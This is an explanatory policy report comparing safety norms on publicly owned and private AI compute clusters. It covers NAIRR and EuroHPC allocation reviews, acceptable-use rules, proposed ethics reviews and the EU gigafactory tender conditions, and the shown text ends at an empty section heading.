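# Would publicly owned AI compute carry different safety norms from private clusters?

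## Who owns AI compute, and what counts as a safety norm

AI developers train and run their models on large numbers of specialised chips, most of which belong to companies. Governments own some too. They paid for many of the first supercomputers, for science and weapons research, and in the last few years they have begun to buy machines for AI and rent time on private ones. Some people who worry about powerful AI want a government, or several governments jointly, to own the largest machines, because they think a public owner would run them more carefully. Others expect the opposite, since a state that owned the machines would have to enforce safety rules on itself. The two sides disagree partly about which safety rules apply to public machines today and who enforces them. The answers depend on what is meant by "public" and "safety", since each word covers several things.

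Compute means the chips, and the time on them, that developers use to train and run AI models. A cluster is many chips in one facility, linked to work on a single job. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model, often hundreds of billions of them, until its outputs are good enough. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. The total equals the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second at top speed, times the length of the run in seconds, times the fraction of top speed the chips reach in practice.

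Chips differ considerably in speed, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates from the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is based on chip specifications, and real performance varies with the job.

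### Forms of ownership

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, counts as public compute any initiative that uses government funds to give particular groups access to computing, including vouchers for a commercial cloud service. The British think tank Common Wealth, which the survey cites, wants a much stricter test, public ownership of AI itself. For safety rules, the source of the money probably matters less than who owns the machine, who runs it day to day and who chooses its jobs. These roles are often split between different organisations.

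In the simplest arrangement, the state both owns and runs the machine. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt University comparison of national programmes, gives Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure as its example. The Japanese system is open to companies as well as researchers and is small compared with private infrastructure.

Contractors run all but one of the US Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories. For example, the department owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which houses some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but UT-Battelle, a partnership of the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle, runs it. Most of the people who enforce the rules at these machines are therefore not civil servants, and the department's rules apply to them through a contract.

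Several states can also own a machine together. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers and split the cost half and half. Jülich, the hosting entity, houses and runs the machine. According to Davies and Vipra, EuroHPC reserves half of the computing time for researchers across the EU and lets member states control the rest, so different bodies can decide who uses the same machine.

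The Indian state buys computing time on chips that companies own. Its IndiaAI programme secured access to more than 18,000 chips from ten companies, which offer them at a discount for an initial 36 months. The US pilot of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) also relies heavily on private contributions. Davies and Vipra find that most existing initiatives mix public and private elements, and they warn that the public side can lose control when it relies on private partners.

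State-linked companies are the hardest to classify. G42, a technology firm in Abu Dhabi, owns the Stargate UAE site, which OpenAI uses. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, has also served as the country's national security adviser. Sitaraman and Parek observe that members of the Emirati royal families both invest in AI projects and head government agencies, which often makes the extent of state involvement unclear. They group China with the UAE because the Chinese government holds stakes in AI firms and influences many of the largest.

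Private clusters can also be owned by one company and used by another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Anthropic even rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from a direct competitor, SpaceXAI. A company's published safety policy may therefore cover its own use of a cluster but not the conduct of the cluster's owner.

### How much of the world's compute is public

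Companies have only recently come to own most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers more than 500 machines. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in that dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell below 20%. Epoch AI estimates that public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year over this period and private capacity grew 2.7-fold.

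The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI computing performance as of March 2025, because owners report unevenly, but Epoch AI believes the overall distribution is broadly representative. The dataset may omit classified government machines, though a site large enough to change the distribution much would probably be hard to hide.

Ownership can also be estimated by tracking chip sales. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates that five "hyperscalers", the giant data-centre companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% includes SpaceXAI, smaller cloud firms, Chinese buyers and a remainder that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not fully break down, so it is not the public share. The "Chinese" category covers companies based in China, whoever owns them. Neither estimate shows what fraction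 of the world's AI chips governments own.

JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about 70 times as much, but it compares one research machine with a whole fleet, much of which was serving around a billion users.

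Comparing individual sites is fairer. When JUPITER opened in September 2025, the largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list was Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, twelve times JUPITER's capacity. By late November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about sixty times JUPITER's capacity. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre whether or not a network joins them, so a site may hold more than one cluster. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Davies and Vipra say that traditional public supercomputer procurement often took more than five years.

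A machine of JUPITER's size is still large enough to matter for safety. An H100's top speed is about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If one project used all of JUPITER for ninety days at 40% of top speed, it would perform 24,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4, or about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, which suggests that JUPITER could carry out about one. GPT-4 was the leading model of 2023 but is far behind today's best, so JUPITER does not count as frontier compute, meaning a cluster large enough to train a model that matches the most capable of its time. But a team that starts from published weights needs far less compute than that to adapt them for useful or harmful purposes.

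The frontier developers do not account for all private compute either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's operating AI chips at 10–15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five best-equipped developers at probably less than half. Rules that applied only to those five would probably have left most of the world's AI chips uncovered.

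*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, lists 185 state-backed AI projects as of June 2026. Infrastructure projects make up 59% of them, and governments announced more of these in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Investment is more concentrated than the announcements, with ten countries accounting for roughly 90% of the disclosed total and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds, though these figures mix plans with money already spent. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, so a government can own a cluster outright and still depend on an American company for its hardware and on American export policy for further deliveries.

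### Why rules attach to compute at all

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than researchers, data or software, because outsiders can detect it, its holder can withhold it and anyone with access can count it. A large training site may cover several football fields and needs a lot of power and cooling, so it is hard to hide. Whoever possesses the chips can refuse a user or, as a last resort, disconnect them, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm once it is public. Chips also have known speeds, so a regulator can write a compute threshold into a rule and check it. Very few firms make these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips in 2024, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

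Control over compute works best before and during training. Afterwards, a copy of the model can run on comparatively little hardware, where it is very difficult to find. Even before then, spotting a data centre does not reveal which models are inside it. The owner has to monitor and report the jobs, which raises privacy problems. Some dangerous narrow models never needed much compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount that a given ability requires. Sastry and colleagues also warn that control over compute can concentrate power, an objection that is particularly awkward if the controller is a state.

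Ownership affects who can monitor and restrict the use of compute. A government that owns a cluster can arrange to see the queue of jobs and cut off a user without passing a law. To do either on a private cluster, it needs a statute, a licence or a contract. This advantage of public ownership matters only if someone in government wants to use it and knows what to look for.

### Four kinds of safety norm

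A safety norm is a rule or settled practice meant to prevent harm from AI, whether or not the law requires it. Debates about public and private clusters often conflate four kinds of safety norm.

Security protects the machine and the weights on it through measures such as locked buildings, vetted staff, network controls and limits on who can copy files. It is part of AI safety because anyone who steals the weights, by hacking or with an insider's help, can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

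Screening determines who may use a cluster and for what. Public clusters usually review applications and grant time, called an allocation, to named projects. A cloud company may check a customer's identity and forbid certain uses in its terms. Screening for safety is easy to confuse with screening for merit or nationality. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) tabulates conditions of access in China, the EU, France, India, the UK and the US. Most of the entries concern location, research quality, publication or national priorities. China's entry includes registration of large language models, but none of the six includes a test for dangerous abilities. A summary table can leave things out, and Davies and Vipra list "development practices and safety requirements" among the conditions that programmes impose, although they found that open publication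 and particular licences were the most common.

Testing before release concerns the model and has little to do with the data center where it runs. Testers try to find out whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen or break into computer systems, and whether it behaves deceptively. The results are most useful when someone has decided in advance which findings would delay a release.

Most compute operators can halt a job that crashes the machine or breaks the terms of use. For AI safety, it matters whether anyone may halt a training run because the model looks dangerous, and whether that person answers to the people who want the run to continue. An advisory committee cannot order a halt, however expert it is.

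A cluster can be strict on one of these norms and lax on another. A weapons laboratory might vet every user and guard its network closely, but not require anyone to test a model trained there before publishing it. A company might test its models at length but run them on rented hardware whose physical security it does not control. Norms against weight theft hardly apply to some models. SK Telecom led the development of A.X K1, a South Korean model that has 519 billion parameters and received government funding. Anyone can download its weights, so guarding them against theft would be pointless, and safety depends almost entirely on what the developers did before publishing them. Public programmes that require open publication may put more projects in this position.

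Different parties are also responsible for different norms among the four. The hosting entity handles security, and whoever allocates time does the screening. Testing normally falls to the developer, who is a visiting user on a shared public machine and a customer on a rented private one. A change of ownership would therefore affect security and screening fairly directly, because the new owner could replace the operator or rewrite the terms of access. It would affect testing only if the owner required testing as a condition of use, which a private owner could also do.

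## How public clusters decide who may compute, and for what

The owners of public clusters routinely turn applicants away because researchers often request more computing time than is available. Most refusals are unrelated to danger, and owners address misuse mainly in the terms that users accept before they log in.

### A request to the US research resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has no central machine. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, has led a pilot that gives researchers free time on university and government clusters, along with services that companies donate. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a slide deck for applicants by Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), describes the steps a request goes through.

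A project must have an AI component, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, though most of the machines are open to foreign citizens. The applicant writes an outline of up to three pages covering the scientific goal, the computing needed, the team's experience and the support it wants. The outline also has a place to note restricted material, such as export-controlled code or health records, presumably so that staff can pick a machine that is allowed to handle it.

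At least two reviewers then read the proposal against six criteria. The first three are "Alignment with the NAIRR Pilot focus areas", "Project readiness and potential for near-term progress" and "Feasibility of the technical approach". The others are the need for the resources, the team's knowledge and experience, and the justification for the amount of computing. None of the six covers harm the resulting model might do. A reviewer who thought a project dangerous could still object, but only under a criterion meant for something else.

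A committee with a representative from every resource provider matches approved projects to machines. Companies that donate services can therefore see proposals, although applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask that these companies not see theirs. Applicants hear within three months and can usually start one to three weeks later. Each project then has up to a year. Its leader files progress reports during that time, and its results must be open.

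Reviewers seem to put much of their effort into arithmetic. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) tells applicants to "show your math!" Its example of an excellent request is for 50,000 hours on GPUs, the usual chips for AI, plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip. If the GPUs were A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, each could perform about 3 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% of top speed, the GPU part would come to 50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. JUPITER could do more than three thousand times as much in ninety days.

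An allocation of that size is too small to train a frontier model, which is a fair argument for a light review, but it is plenty for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a published model. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* also stated in 2024 that there were "no defined upper limits" on the computing applicants could request.

NAIRR has favoured safety as a research topic but has not required teams studying other subjects, such as crop yields, to show that their own models are safe. In its first call, in 2024, the NAIRR Pilot gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including ways to assure that a model "obeys safety guarantees". A few months later safety was one topic among many. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, listed "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" alongside cancer treatment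 and agriculture. The 2025 list that Michael and Middelkoop present does not mention safety by name, though it includes work to "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". (Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.)

### A request to a European AI Factory

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) gives European companies and scientists free access to AI Factories, which are supercomputers suited to AI, with support staff. The scrutiny depends on the route. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes the quickest one. A start-up or a beginner sends a brief application, staff check that it is eligible and technically sound, and the user can be on the machine within two working days. This route has "no competitive selection process" and provides a small allocation for up to three months. Companies that need more can use a "Fast Lane"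 or a "Large Scale" route, and an expert group chooses among the applicants for the "Large Scale" route.

Scientists apply through a separate call. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) offers support for AI in science "with a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence", machine learning and large general-purpose models. However, reviewers score proposals on "excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation", with no separate score for ethics.

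EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024), which covered a similar route with the same three criteria, shows the scoring system most clearly. A review office first checked the paperwork, and the hosting entity then decided whether the job was technically feasible. Finally, two independent experts marked each criterion from 0 to 5, and a proposal needed at least 3 on each and at least 10 in total. Proposals that passed received computing time in order of arrival until it ran out, so a higher score gave no priority over an earlier proposal.

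"Impact" in this scheme meant the project's "potential impacts and contributions". This definition did not require experts to look for harm, though an expert could reasonably read it to include harm and mark a worrying project down. Two experts chosen for their knowledge of climate modelling, for example, may not recognise a dangerous capability.

The allocations were substantial. A successful applicant for MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona received 32,000 node-hours. Each node has four H100s, so this was 128,000 chip-hours, or about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% of top speed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so the award would have been enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch on about four trillion tokens. That model would be far behind the frontier, but a specialised one of the same size, trained on biological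 data for example, might deserve a closer look.

Within three months of finishing, the project leader had to send in a final report with the results and feedback on the service. A team that didn't risked losing its chance of future awards. NAIRR's procedure also ends with a report. Neither published procedure has a step where someone other than the developers tests the finished model.

### Larger American awards, and the British machines

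The Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards much bigger blocks of time. It allocates up to 60% of the time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and Aurora, at Argonne, through an annual competition open to researchers anywhere in the world. Awards on Frontier can reach about a million node-hours. With four AMD accelerators per node and the same 40% assumption, that is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times the NAIRR example. These larger awards get a more thorough review, but the extra effort goes into scientific merit, judged by panels of scientists, and whether the software can make good use of so large a machine, judged by computing specialists. The laboratories also vet foreign users and check for export-controlled information, more to prevent espionage than to prevent a harmful model.

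The UK's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two government-funded machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Small requests go through a light "gateway" route and larger ones through competitive calls. In 2023 the British government promised its new AI Safety Institute priority access to the resource, a commitment that neither NAIRR nor EuroHPC has matched. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Priority access would help a safety team that competes for chips with better-funded colleagues, though it does not make anyone else's project safer.

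### What the rules of use forbid

Users need an allocation and must also accept the machine's acceptable-use policy. These policies contain most of the public programmes' rules on weapons and misuse.

In its 2024 call, EuroHPC JU required each applicant to promise "to not use the project results for military purposes". The promise bound only the applicant, so if the team published its model, an army could download it without breaking any commitment. EuroHPC JU named a penalty for a missing report, but the call named none for breaking the promise.

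American public clusters have no general ban on military work, and several exist for it. Their prohibitions are narrower. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), an Energy Department laboratory in Colorado, bans the design or development of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, as well as illegal, fraudulent and malicious activity. It also bars citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan and North Korea. Users must renew their agreement every year.

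A different kind of rule applies to the NSF-funded machines available through the ACCESS programme, some of which also serve NAIRR. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) allows users to do only work "consistent with the stated allocation request goals". A team that won time to study medical images and used it to train a model on virus genomes would breach the policy, even though it contains no clause about biology. The rule is useful because it limits a team to the work it proposed. But project leaders vet and supervise their own users, so a leader who changes course is unlikely to report it.

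All these rules are about what the user intends, but a model can have dangerous capabilities that nobody intended. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) gives the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could repurpose to design toxic substances. The drug researchers would not have broken a ban on weapons design, and they could answer every question on the application honestly. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, whose abilities even their developers find hard to predict before training. To catch it, somebody has to ask what other people could do with the model and then, preferably, test it.

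### How companies screen users

Commercial cloud providers have acceptable-use policies similar to those of public clusters. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rules, for example, also concern conduct and intent. They forbid illegal and fraudulent activity, incitement to violence and attacks on other systems. A separate policy for AWS's AI services forbids using them to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control.

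A public cluster screens users more heavily than a private one before giving them access, even if it screens for the wrong things from a safety point of view. A cloud customer does not have to explain the purpose of a job to a panel of experts. Renting a few chips takes little more than an email address and a payment card. A customer who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract, and the provider will want to know who is paying, but for commercial reasons. Someone planning to misuse a model would probably rather rent from a cloud provider than send a public cluster a research plan and a list of team members.

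Companies that sell access to a model rather than chips are stricter. The customer sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software use a service remotely, and never receives the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models themselves, so they can monitor requests for signs of misuse and suspend accounts. A NAIRR researcher who uses donated OpenAI credits has to follow OpenAI's rules as well as NAIRR's.

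Inside an AI developer, the users are employees, and managers divide up the chips. Developers rarely publish how they do it. The best-known case is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Outsiders know this only because people left and talked, whereas anyone can see that safety slipped down NAIRR's priorities by comparing its successive lists.

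### Who sees more of what users do

A public operator usually knows more about its users than a cloud company does, because it has a written plan, the names of the team and a final report. Some operators can also read everything on their systems. NLR warns users that they have no expectation of privacy and that staff may open any file without telling them, keep copies of network traffic indefinitely and share what they find with the police. Few commercial customers would put a valuable model on a machine under those terms. AWS, by contrast, agrees not to access customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law.

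Cloud companies can still see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and for how long, without reading any of the customer's data, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Providers can use this information to estimate the size of a training run and flag one above some threshold, but they can't tell from it what the model is for.

A developer that trains on its own cluster has the fullest view of the work, because it has the code, the data, the logs, the model and staff who understand them. Outsiders see only what it publishes or what a law compels it to disclose. A public host has less of this expertise and monitors for other purposes. ACCESS lists the purposes of its logs as administration, operations, accounting, monitoring and security. A technician who checks those logs for stolen passwords will not notice that a model has developed a dangerous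 capability.

NAIRR and EuroHPC JU give the public information about their projects that private clusters do not. NAIRR posts each project's leader, title, abstract and allocation, and under its 2024 call EuroHPC JU could publish final reports a year after a project ended. A journalist or a worried scientist can at least find out that a project exists. But an abstract is a poor guide to a model's abilities, and the European reports appear long after anyone could have stopped the training.

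### Attempts to put safety into the allocation process

Reformers have tried several times to make a safety or ethics review part of getting compute.

Congress set up the NAIRR Task Force, with members from government, universities and private organisations, to design the resource before the pilot began. Its report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people. The board would help write criteria for judging research proposals, advise on "AI risks and blind spots" and handle complaints. Every user would take a course before getting access and again each year. The plan also adopted the "Five Safes", a scheme used for confidential data, in which an operator checks the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs.

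Even if fully implemented, this safety regime would have been limited. The criteria for proposals were to cover privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, so they would have been more likely to catch a biased hiring tool than a model that could assist with a cyberattack. "Safe outputs" referred to preventing the unauthorised release of data, not to the content a model generates. The board would only have advised the organisation running NAIRR, which would also have chosen the board's members.

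The pilot kept few of the plan's ethics requirements. It retained the quick route for small requests, peer review for larger ones and the secure zone for sensitive data, but the steps and criteria that Dahan and colleagues list include no ethics evaluation and no compulsory yearly course. The first call, issued under President Biden, already had no ethics criterion, even though the Task Force had drawn on his Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The change of government in 2025 therefore probably doesn't explain the omission. Speed may be a better explanation, because a pilot that uses other institutions' machines tends to use their review procedures as well.

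The pilot is now giving way to a permanent organisation. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids for an Operations Center that must build a web portal, convene a forum of users and set security requirements. It allows NSF to form its own advisory board but does not require an ethics board. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center won the award in September 2026 and will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award of $35 million over five years comes to about $7 million a year, roughly a ninth of the $55–65 million a year the Task Force had wanted for the equivalent body, and a review board would have to compete with help desks and training for funds. The centre could still add one, because within a year it must submit a plan for handling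 allocations.

Heim and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, made two proposals closer to today's concerns. The first was that NAIRR should host large models, or connect to models that others host, and let researchers study them through an API. Academics could then examine powerful models they could not afford to train. Those who had built their own model could share it without giving everyone the weights, while NAIRR watched for abuse and limited access to the riskiest models.

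Roughly half of this happened. Academics got modest access to commercial models, on the companies' terms. According to NSF, OpenAI committed up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers on climate-related projects. The other half, a shared platform where academics could release their own models under controls, conflicted with NAIRR's rule that results must be open. The Task Force later recommended open source as the default for products of federal funding.

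Heim and Anderljung's second proposal was to set stricter requirements for projects that use more compute. Small projects would describe their plans, sign a code of conduct, and undergo spot checks to confirm they were doing what they had said. The largest would face an extended review, rules on publication, and outside audits or "red team" exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They suggested different thresholds for different fields, because leading protein-folding models need much less compute than language models. Compute is a useful measure because an allocation office knows how much a project will use before it starts, when no one yet knows what the model will be able to do.

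The Task Force adopted the principle that "as the size of the request grows larger, the bar for review increases". By this it meant that larger requests would require longer proposals with better estimates of the resources needed. NAIRR therefore has tiers of review, and could attach safety conditions to the upper tiers without redesigning the review process.

Stanford University offers a working model for such a review, which it applied to grants of money. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with the university's institute for human-centred AI. Applicants had to write a short statement of their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. After the usual scientific review, a panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statements and asked for changes or a conversation when it was not satisfied. The institute released no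 money until the panel had finished.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to consult the people affected, dual use (harmful applications of well-meant work) and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded felt that the process had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All respondents were willing to go through it again. That is encouraging, since researchers often resent ethics paperwork, but the sample was small and came from one university. Because the survey measured only researchers' opinions of the review, it could not show whether the review prevented any harm, or whether a panel of this kind would spot a dangerous capability in a large model.

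The same approach would work for compute, as a programme could withhold the login until the panel finished its review. The number of projects would be harder to handle. According to Bruch, the NAIRR pilot served about 900 teams in its first two and a half years, or around 360 a year, nearly nine times Stanford's load. Reviewing only the largest requests, as Heim and Anderljung's tiers would suggest, might reduce the load to one a panel could manage, but it would miss small projects in sensitive fields.

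California has gone furthest in writing safety into the purpose of a public cluster. Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 state law best known for the duties it places on frontier developers, also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud cluster that the University of California would host if possible. The law creates a consortium to design the cluster, with the stated aim of advancing AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that also proposed a public cluster, because of its rules for developers.

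The CalCompute provisions take effect only once the legislature funds them, and the law sets no test that a project or a model must pass. Instead, the consortium is to recommend how CalCompute should choose its projects, in a report due by 1 January 2027. Unless that report makes "safe" a criterion that reviewers must score, California's calls for applications will be like Europe's, which state an ethical purpose but award no marks for it.

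## Safety conditions when the state pays but does not own

Few governments can afford a cluster near the frontier, so some pay for part of a private one and use the contract to set conditions. The European Union has the most ambitious plan of this kind. In July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which already owns the JUPITER supercomputer, invited companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories" and offered to buy some of their computing time. A full-sized gigafactory would have at least three times JUPITER's capacity.

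No gigafactory exists yet. Bidding for the three largest closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for the other four until 4 February 2027, so that all member states can finish their budget procedures. The tender documents show which conditions the public side asked for, but it is too early to know how well anyone will enforce them.

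### What the public money buys

The EuroHPC Regulation, which governs the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU), originally covered the purchase of supercomputers. The Council of the EU considered it "not sufficient" for gigafactories and amended it through Regulation 2026/150, in force since 20 January 2026. A new Article 12b allows the JU and national governments to jointly buy computing time from private gigafactories, caps EU spending on each one, and provides for a Public Governance Body to oversee them.

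Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a large gigafactory must start with at least 40,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 100,000. The EU would pay up to €200 million in the first phase and perhaps €800 million more in the second. A medium-sized gigafactory must start with 25,000 and grow to 75,000, and would be eligible for half as much EU money. The EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment for either size, and national governments must contribute at least as much as the EU. A consortium would have to spend about €1.18 billion on equipment to qualify for the full €200 million.

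The two public contributions together can reach 34% of the equipment cost. Their share of the whole project is smaller, because the consortium also pays for the building, electricity and staff. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the headline investment at €30 billion, but only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. With matching funds from national governments, that comes to roughly 7% of the €30 billion. The EU's other €4 billion depends on a long-term budget that member states have not yet agreed.

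EuroHPC JU also counts H100-equivalents more generously than Epoch AI does. Its formula averages performance across several numerical precisions and rates Google's TPUv7 at 3.34 H100s, compared with 2.3 on Epoch AI's 8-bit measure. About 30,000 TPUv7s would therefore qualify as a large gigafactory, though Epoch AI would count them as 69,000 H100-equivalents. On either measure, the site would be less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2.

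The public side gets computing time for its money and no shares in the company. EuroHPC JU describes itself as an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose commitment helps a project raise money. According to its preliminary slides for bidders, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), the public buyers would pay every quarter for services already delivered. They could allocate their computing hours to anyone or resell them.

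### Conditions on the whole site

The state can reject any bid that fails a safety condition, or it can score bids on the condition and let bidders decide how far to meet it. After signing, it can enforce the condition by withholding payment or, as a last resort, terminating the contract. If the condition is meant to cover other customers, the owner also has to write it into its contracts with them.

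Some of the gigafactory requirements repeat existing law. Each site must comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, but that law puts most of its duties on those who develop or deploy AI systems, so a consortium that only rents out chips would have little to do under it. Bidders must also show that they comply with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important services, which already applies to large data-centre and cloud companies. NIS2 requires these companies to manage security risks and to give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, but it does not cover what a model can do.

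Repeating the law in a contract still has some value because it gives the buyer its own reason to check compliance. EuroHPC JU also sets a few requirements beyond the law. For example, a consortium needs certification under ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, or a dated plan to get it, as well as a plan for moving to encryption that quantum computers could not break.

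The tender describes a gigafactory as "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI". The assurances bidders must give in support concern where the data is, which country's courts have jurisdiction, and whether foreign companies or laws could interfere with the site. "Trustworthy" seems to mean mainly that no foreign government can access the data.

EuroHPC JU wants gigafactories to support dual-use work, including defence research, as long as the operator adds stronger security. They are not required to handle classified information. This is looser than the rule for EuroHPC JU's own machines, whose users had to promise in 2024 not to use their results for military purposes. The change may be sensible, because a commercial site that banned all military work would lose customers, but private ownership has still brought a weaker restriction on use.

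### Who screens the users

The most far-reaching condition requires a gigafactory to screen its users across the entire site "without exception", including users of any chips that a cloud company rents there and resells. This is a big concession for a customer with a minority stake in the project's revenue to win, because it affects deals between private companies over chips that the public side has not paid for.

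The screening is mostly about foreign influence. If an access agreement with an organisation from outside the EU might raise concerns about Europe's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy, or security", the Public Governance Body must approve it first. A European company that wanted to train a risky biological model would not need the body's approval under this rule. The June slides limited users to those from "like-minded countries", but the July tender opens the sites to "a global user base" with screening.

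EuroHPC JU plans to give the Public Governance Body one representative from the European Commission and one from each national authority that buys computing time. Besides approving sensitive foreign access, the body can veto a substantial change in a gigafactory's ownership or finances, or a significant change in its strategic purpose. It will also monitor the types of users and how the operator screens them. If the screening looks weak, the body "may suggest" further measures, so it has much less power over ordinary screening than over a sale of the company.

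None of the listed powers lets the body stop a training run. The public buyers could threaten to end the contract, but the consortium owns the machine and could keep running it for other customers. Ending the contract would also end the public side's right to supervise the site. The threat is strong only while the consortium needs the money, and ending the contract is a poor response to an emergency when a job must be halted within hours.

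### The exemption for anchor customers

A consortium may rent capacity to hyperscalers as anchor customers, alongside governments. Hyperscalers can keep "operational autonomy" over their part of the site and need not meet the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest. For instance, the rules on keeping data within the EU do not cover services a hyperscaler sells to its own customers from the site. Hyperscalers are still subject to screening and EU law.

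This arrangement was controversial before the tender came out. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, argued in a letter that it would be "inconsistent" to give hyperscalers access to publicly funded capacity when the programme was meant to reduce their dominance. EuroHPC JU's final terms partly reflect that view. An EU-controlled company must coordinate each gigafactory, and an organisation established in the EU must host it, but hyperscalers may still rent space.

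The dispute was about economic independence, but the exemption also makes safety screening harder. The consortium does not know who the hyperscaler's customers are, so to meet its screening duty it would have to put reporting requirements into the hyperscaler's lease. The hyperscaler could then threaten to rent elsewhere. EuroHPC JU expects gigafactories to depend on a few large customers in their early years, so that is when they will be least able to refuse such a tenant.

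### What earns a bidder marks

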